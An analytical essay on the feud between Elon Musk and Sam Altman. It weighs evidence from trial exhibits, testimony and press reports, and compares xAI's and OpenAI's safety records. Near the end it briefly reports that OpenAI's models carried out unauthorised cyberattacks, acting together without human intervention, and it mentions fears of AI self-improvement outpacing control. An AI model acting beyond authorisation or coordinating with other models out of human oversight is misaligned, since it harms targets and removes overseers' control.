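In December 2024, after Musk had spent about $300 million helping to elect Trump, Sorkin asked Altman at DealBook whether he was worried about Musk's political power. Altman said he believed "pretty strongly" that Musk would do the right thing, and that it would be "profoundly un-American" to use political power to hurt competitors and help one's own businesses. Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO 'not that worried' about Elon Musk's relationship with Trump* includes Altman's caveat that he might be wrong. He also told Weiss that a person could be a jerk on Twitter and still not abuse a political role.

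Altman repeated the prediction to Bloomberg in an interview published on 5 January 2025. He expected Musk to do all sorts of bad things, but not to abuse his political power "to mess with a business competitor". He said, "I don't think he'll do that. I genuinely don't." Hetzner (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says Elon Musk won’t abuse his political power* that Altman again conceded he might be wrong. This is a much better claim to test than one about insecurity, because Altman specified what Musk would not do.

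In May, OpenAI and several partners were negotiating with G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, to build a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi. White House officials told the Wall Street Journal that Musk learned of the deal shortly before Trump's tour of the Gulf and was angry about it. He then joined the trip. *Elon Musk Tried to Block Sam Altman's Big AI Deal* (Mattioli, Dawsey and Brown) reports that he warned G42 on a call that Trump would never approve the plan unless it included xAI. After Musk complained, Trump and his officials reviewed the terms and decided to go ahead. The partners announced the deal on 22 May, a week later than they had hoped.

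If this account is right, Altman's prediction was wrong. Musk was a close adviser to the president and was telling a foreign company what the president would approve, which goes beyond the lobbying for a share of contracts that chief executives do all the time. He did not get what he asked for, but Altman had predicted that he would not try. The deal went ahead with OpenAI, although xAI was on a shortlist of American companies with conditional approval to buy chips under the wider agreement between the two countries.

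The evidence is fairly good, but it comes from anonymous sources. Musk did not immediately respond to the Journal's request for comment. CNBC's own source also said that Musk had argued Trump would not approve the deal, according to a copy of CNBC's report on Newsio (2025), but that person may have been one of the Journal's sources too. The Independent's *Musk tried to block massive Trump-backed Mideast AI deal* relied on the Journal, so it adds no confirmation.

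White House officials told the Journal that Musk did not want a deal that seemed to benefit Altman, but one senior official said Musk had raised concerns about "fairness for all AI companies". A demand to include xAI fits a commercial motive, and dislike of Altman may have played a part. The Journal's account mentions no objection about safety.

Altman may not have been as confident as he sounded. Fortune (2024) described him as "trying to make nice" at DealBook, and he gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. By calling such conduct un-American in advance, he may also have been trying to make it more embarrassing for Musk. When Bloomberg Television asked him in February 2025 whether Musk's position in the White House worried him, he answered, "Maybe I should, but not particularly."

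## What private messages, testimony and conduct show

Musk and Altman chose their words on X and in interviews for the public. The private messages and sworn testimony that their lawsuit put on the record are usually better evidence of what each man wanted. But lawyers on both sides selected messages that helped their case, and the sender of a private text may be trying to win over the recipient.

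### The texts of February 2023

Altman texted Musk on 18 February 2023, the same month Musk complained on Twitter that Microsoft effectively controlled OpenAI. Altman recalled an old television interview in which Musk described how hard it was when his heroes attacked him. "you're my hero and that's what it feels like when you attack openai," he wrote. He admitted that OpenAI had made mistakes. But he thought it had ensured that neither Google nor anyone else was on a path to "unilateral control over AGI", and he believed that he and Musk both considered it critical to prevent that.

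Musk replied that he did not mean to be hurtful and apologised, "but the fate of civilization is at stake". Altman agreed, but asked what OpenAI should do differently and said he could not see how attacks on Twitter helped civilization. He also promised that OpenAI's recruiting would not hurt Tesla. The exchange, a trial exhibit, appears in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026).

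These texts are some of the best evidence that Musk was motivated by concern about safety, because he gave the danger to civilization as his reason in private. But he did not say what OpenAI was doing wrong, and the published exchange does not include an answer to Altman's question. Altman's warmth may have been partly tactical. Nine days earlier he had asked Shivon Zilis, the former liaison between Musk and OpenAI, whether he should "tweet something nice about Elon".

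Musk formed xAI on 9 March, 19 days after the exchange. He may still have been sincere, since someone who thinks civilization is at stake and distrusts the leading laboratory might well start another one, as he and Altman had done in response to Google. But from then on, his warnings about OpenAI could also help his own business.

On 22 March Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI argues that this amounted to asking only OpenAI to stop, since nobody else had a system at that level. Many of the signatories had no competing company, so the letter was not just a commercial tactic. But a pause would also have given Musk's company, then 13 days old, a chance to catch up.

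### Money and competition

In October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, Musk texted Altman that he was "disturbed to see OpenAI with a $20B valuation" and called it "a bait and switch", according to the index of trial exhibits at Tech Emails. xAI did not exist yet, so competition between it and OpenAI cannot explain the message. It reads as the complaint of a donor who thinks others are profiting from his gift, and he does not mention dangerous AI in the quoted words. Altman answered that he held no shares, and that the capped-profit structure let the board cancel everyone's shares if safety required it.

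The evidence for a commercial motive gets stronger after 2023. On 3 February 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, texted Musk to offer help with his government cost-cutting work. Musk replied by asking whether Zuckerberg was open to "bidding on the OpenAI IP [intellectual property] with me and some others". *2 years after Musk challenged Zuckerberg to a cage match* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg offered to discuss it by phone, but that neither he nor Meta signed a letter of intent or made a bid. Musk's group made a bid a week after the text.

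Meta was an odd partner for someone trying to rescue a charity. It was building its own AI and, according to a statement in the court filings, trying to poach OpenAI's employees with pay packages of $100 million or more. Musk also asked about the technology and did not mention the nonprofit. But Meta had published its Llama models for anyone to download, which was closer to the open OpenAI that Musk said he wanted. The text also makes it harder to conclude that he was after control, since he was inviting another powerful chief executive to join him. His lawyers called his exchanges with Zuckerberg "tangential and prejudicial" and tried to keep them out of the trial.

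On 25 April 2026, two days before jury selection, Musk texted Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to ask about a settlement. The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* reports that Brockman suggested Musk drop his claims against the individual defendants, but Mahoning Matters' *Elon Musk threatens to make Sam Altman to most hated man* reports that he suggested both sides drop their claims. Musk replied that by the end of the week Brockman and Altman "will be the most hated men in America".

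OpenAI's lawyers argued that the message "tends to prove motive and bias", and that Musk was suing "to attack a competitor and its principals". Gonzalez Rogers ruled it inadmissible because it was part of settlement talks, so the jury never saw it. The message shows that Musk was angry and willing to threaten Altman's and Brockman's reputations. But the word "competitor" comes from the lawyers, and a donor who believed the two men had cheated him could have sent the same message.

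Musk's testimony about distillation, which means training one AI model on the output of another, is firmer evidence of competition. Cross-examining him on 30 April, OpenAI's lawyer asked whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Musk said that AI companies generally did it and, when pressed, answered "Partly". He was under oath and the answer did not help him, which makes it more credible. xAI was therefore using OpenAI's work to compete with it while Musk was suing OpenAI. The testimony is some evidence of how xAI built Grok, but much weaker evidence of why Musk sued.

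OpenAI's leaders had commercial motives too. On 1 October 2022 Altman told his board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI system, that people could run on their own computers. He thought it would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded", according to the trial record quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. The first reason could be about safety, but the second is plainly about competition. The proposal also complicates Musk's complaint that OpenAI had become closed, because Altman was willing to publish a model when doing so would hurt competitors.

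Brockman's private journals are more damaging. In one entry he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In another he called his commitment to the nonprofit "a lie". When Gonzalez Rogers let the case go ahead in January 2026, she wrote that the entries "suggest Brockman intended to deceive". OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's side had cherry-picked them from hundreds of pages of reflective writing. The jury never ruled on the point, and the journals are evidence about Brockman, not Altman. Still, Musk's claim that people at OpenAI wanted to get rich from it has some basis in their own words.

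### Who would be in charge

In 2017 Musk considered a for-profit company partly because of competition from China. On 21 July he forwarded an article about China's AI ambitions and called it "Maybe another reason to change course". Brockman proposed that OpenAI remain a nonprofit until the end of the year, become a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually turn into a government project. Musk replied that he had "a tentative game plan". Three weeks later an OpenAI program beat leading human players at the video game Dota 2, and Musk wrote that it was time for the next step.

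At the trial, Musk testified that he could have started OpenAI as an ordinary company but "deliberately chose" a nonprofit "for the public good", according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. He did fund the nonprofit. But his emails from 2015 and 2017 show he was open to a for-profit company, so his objection to what OpenAI became cannot simply be that it makes a profit.

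Control mattered more in those talks. In their email of 20 September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman reminded Musk that he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. Brockman testified in May 2026 that Musk "said people needed to know he was in charge". As a defendant, Brockman had reason to describe Musk that way, but the email, written more than eight years earlier, supports his testimony.

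Musk's proposal was less absolute than this suggests. He told the others that if everyone they invited onto the board turned out to be against them, "we should probably lose". He had also said he did not want to control the final AGI. OpenAI claims that he told the founders on a call that he did not care about the shares personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. OpenAI has published no message from him that confirms this.

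Altman resisted Musk's terms. Sutskever and Brockman wrote in their email that Altman had "stood his ground" on long-term control while they were ready to ignore the question, and that he acted as a counterbalance to Musk. They also wrote that they could not fully trust Altman's judgement because they did not understand what he wanted. The email is evidence of a contest over control in which both Musk and Altman had a stake, though only Musk was asking for a majority of the shares.

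The founders all thought the danger of AI depended partly on who controlled it. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create an AI dictatorship, and Sutskever and Brockman then raised the same fear about Musk.

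### Safety and the limits of the trial

Musk's public warnings about AI began more than eight years before he founded xAI, so he did not invent them to promote Grok. On his first day of testimony, he said that AI "could kill us all". According to Fortune (2026), he traced OpenAI's founding to an argument with Google co-founder Larry Page, who he said had called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who unfairly favours their own species.

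We have only Musk's word for Page's insult, but an email from January 2018 suggests that he cared about safety in private. Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI should put more effort into the problem of controlling AI, "rather than the fig leaf you've noted in other institutions". Musk had evidently been complaining about token safety work elsewhere. But in his own emails from that winter, Musk mostly demanded more money and faster progress. He feared that Google would win, which was a reason to speed up.

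People with no stake in xAI shared Musk's complaint about OpenAI's mission. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked to submit a brief in the case through Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard. They argued that the company had abandoned its nonprofit roots and that the court should not let the nonprofit give up control. Fortune (2025) reports that one of them, Todor Markov, called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had "directly lied to employees". The alleged lie was about how much Altman knew of agreements that barred departing staff from ever criticising OpenAI. Markov had since joined Anthropic, a competitor, but he and the others had seen some of what they described while working at OpenAI.

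Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief because it made factual claims and did not help her with the legal questions then before her. She did not rule on whether the claims were true. Even if they were, they would show that Musk's criticism of OpenAI had merit, but not that it was why he sued.

In May 2025 OpenAI gave up its plan to free the business from the nonprofit's control. Musk's lawyer said the same day that the lawsuit would continue. Under the structure completed that October, the nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. This concession should have partly met Musk's concern about nonprofit control, but he still objected to private investors and executives profiting from a charity.

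The trial could not test the safety explanation for the feud, because Gonzalez Rogers excluded the subject. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers before the jurors came in. The legal question was whether OpenAI had broken promises attached to Musk's donations, and the answer did not depend on whether its systems were safe.

Her limit affected what the experts could say. Musk's lawyers paid Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, $5,000 an hour to testify. PC Gamer reported that he had discussed human extinction in pre-trial testimony in December 2025. On the stand, he spoke about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and users who become psychotic after growing attached to chatbots. Neither the verdict for OpenAI nor Musk's testimony about extinction establishes which company is more careful.

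### How the two companies behave

Independent ratings offer a better comparison. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded AI companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), OpenAI received a C overall, just below Anthropic's C+, the highest grade. xAI failed and fell from fourth place to seventh.

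The panel found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. The company had published thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to the decision whether to release a model. OpenAI did best of the companies at assessing risks, but the panel wanted it to stop its leaders from overruling its safety advisory group, and to test models before using them widely inside the company. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached dangerous limits.

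The index relies partly on what companies publish or tell the institute, so it may underrate a company that does careful work without disclosing it. Bias against Musk is unlikely to explain xAI's grade, because he gave the institute $10 million in 2015 and signed its 2023 letter calling for a pause. Russell, his side's expert witness, also sat on the panel.

Both companies have also had serious failures. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, including praise of Hitler, and xAI apologised. Around the start of 2026 people used Grok to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images. OpenAI's models carried out unauthorised cyberattacks in 2026, working together without human intervention. The cyberattacks are closer to the loss of control that OpenAI's founders feared in 2015, while Grok's failures mostly involved harmful content. OpenAI's record gives Musk good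 grounds to criticise it. But he has far more power over xAI, whose record is worse on the measures the panel used, and that is hard to reconcile with safety being his main motive.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the industry "must slow the pace" at which it improves its models. He was particularly worried that AI systems would begin to improve themselves faster than companies could control them, and he cited the cyberattacks by OpenAI's models. Altman and Musk both backed him the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*).

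This agreement suggests that the two men differ little on whether AI is dangerous or whether development should slow down, but it did not end the feud. The quarrel over Cursor, which SpaceX owns according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Cut off AI Models For Spacex-Owned Cursor* (2026), was only two weeks old, and in October both men were insulting each other again in interviews. If they were mainly quarrelling about how fast to develop AI, agreeing on it should have helped, though Musk could still say that he does not trust Altman to keep to a slowdown.

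The endorsements also don't prove that either man will slow down. Posting requires little sacrifice, and a slowdown that binds everyone would not put either company at a disadvantage. It might even help SpaceXAI catch up. Musk also does business with Amodei, whose company rents computing capacity from SpaceXAI. He had already backed a pause in March 2023, while he was starting a new AI company. A real sacrifice, such as delaying a model that was ready for release, would be better evidence.

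### How outside observers read the feud

TheStreet's article in Mahoning Matters gave a commercial explanation, arguing that the text to Brockman made it harder for Musk to present the lawsuit as anything but "competitive revenge". Gonzalez Rogers, also sceptical, remarked to the lawyers that, for all his warnings, Musk was building a company "in the exact same space". The distillation testimony, Musk's approach to Zuckerberg and his reported attempt to get xAI into the Abu Dhabi deal support this view. Competition has made the feud worse but did not start it, since it does not explain the break in 2017 or Musk's complaint in October 2022, when he had no competing AI laboratory.

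The Next Web prefers the control reading. It argues that Musk objects only to "concentrated control by people other than him". Its evidence is SpaceX's share structure, which gives him most of the votes. That is fairly weak, since the founders of Meta and Google hold similar shares and nobody infers from this that they want to control AGI. The 2017 emails are much better evidence, because they show Musk asking for control of this particular technology while warning that someone else might misuse it. The control reading explains his conduct both before and after xAI. It explains the invitation to Zuckerberg less well, unless Musk expected to be in charge of the joint bid.

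SecurityWeek comes closest to explaining the feud by concern over AI safety. It treats how to protect humanity from AI, the question that first united the two men, as central to the trial. The early warnings and the February 2023 texts show that this concern was real. But Musk and Altman gave similar answers to that question in 2015 and again in September 2026, so it cannot by itself explain why they fell out.

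Russell testified that whichever company develops AGI first would gain a very large and growing lead, and that the "winner take all" struggle for it is itself a threat to humanity. If so, two people who sincerely fear the technology may each conclude that they have to build it first. This fits the emails of 2015 to 2018, in which the founders called for more computing power because they feared Google. Russell's argument offers less support for Musk's side, which hired him, because xAI is in the same race.
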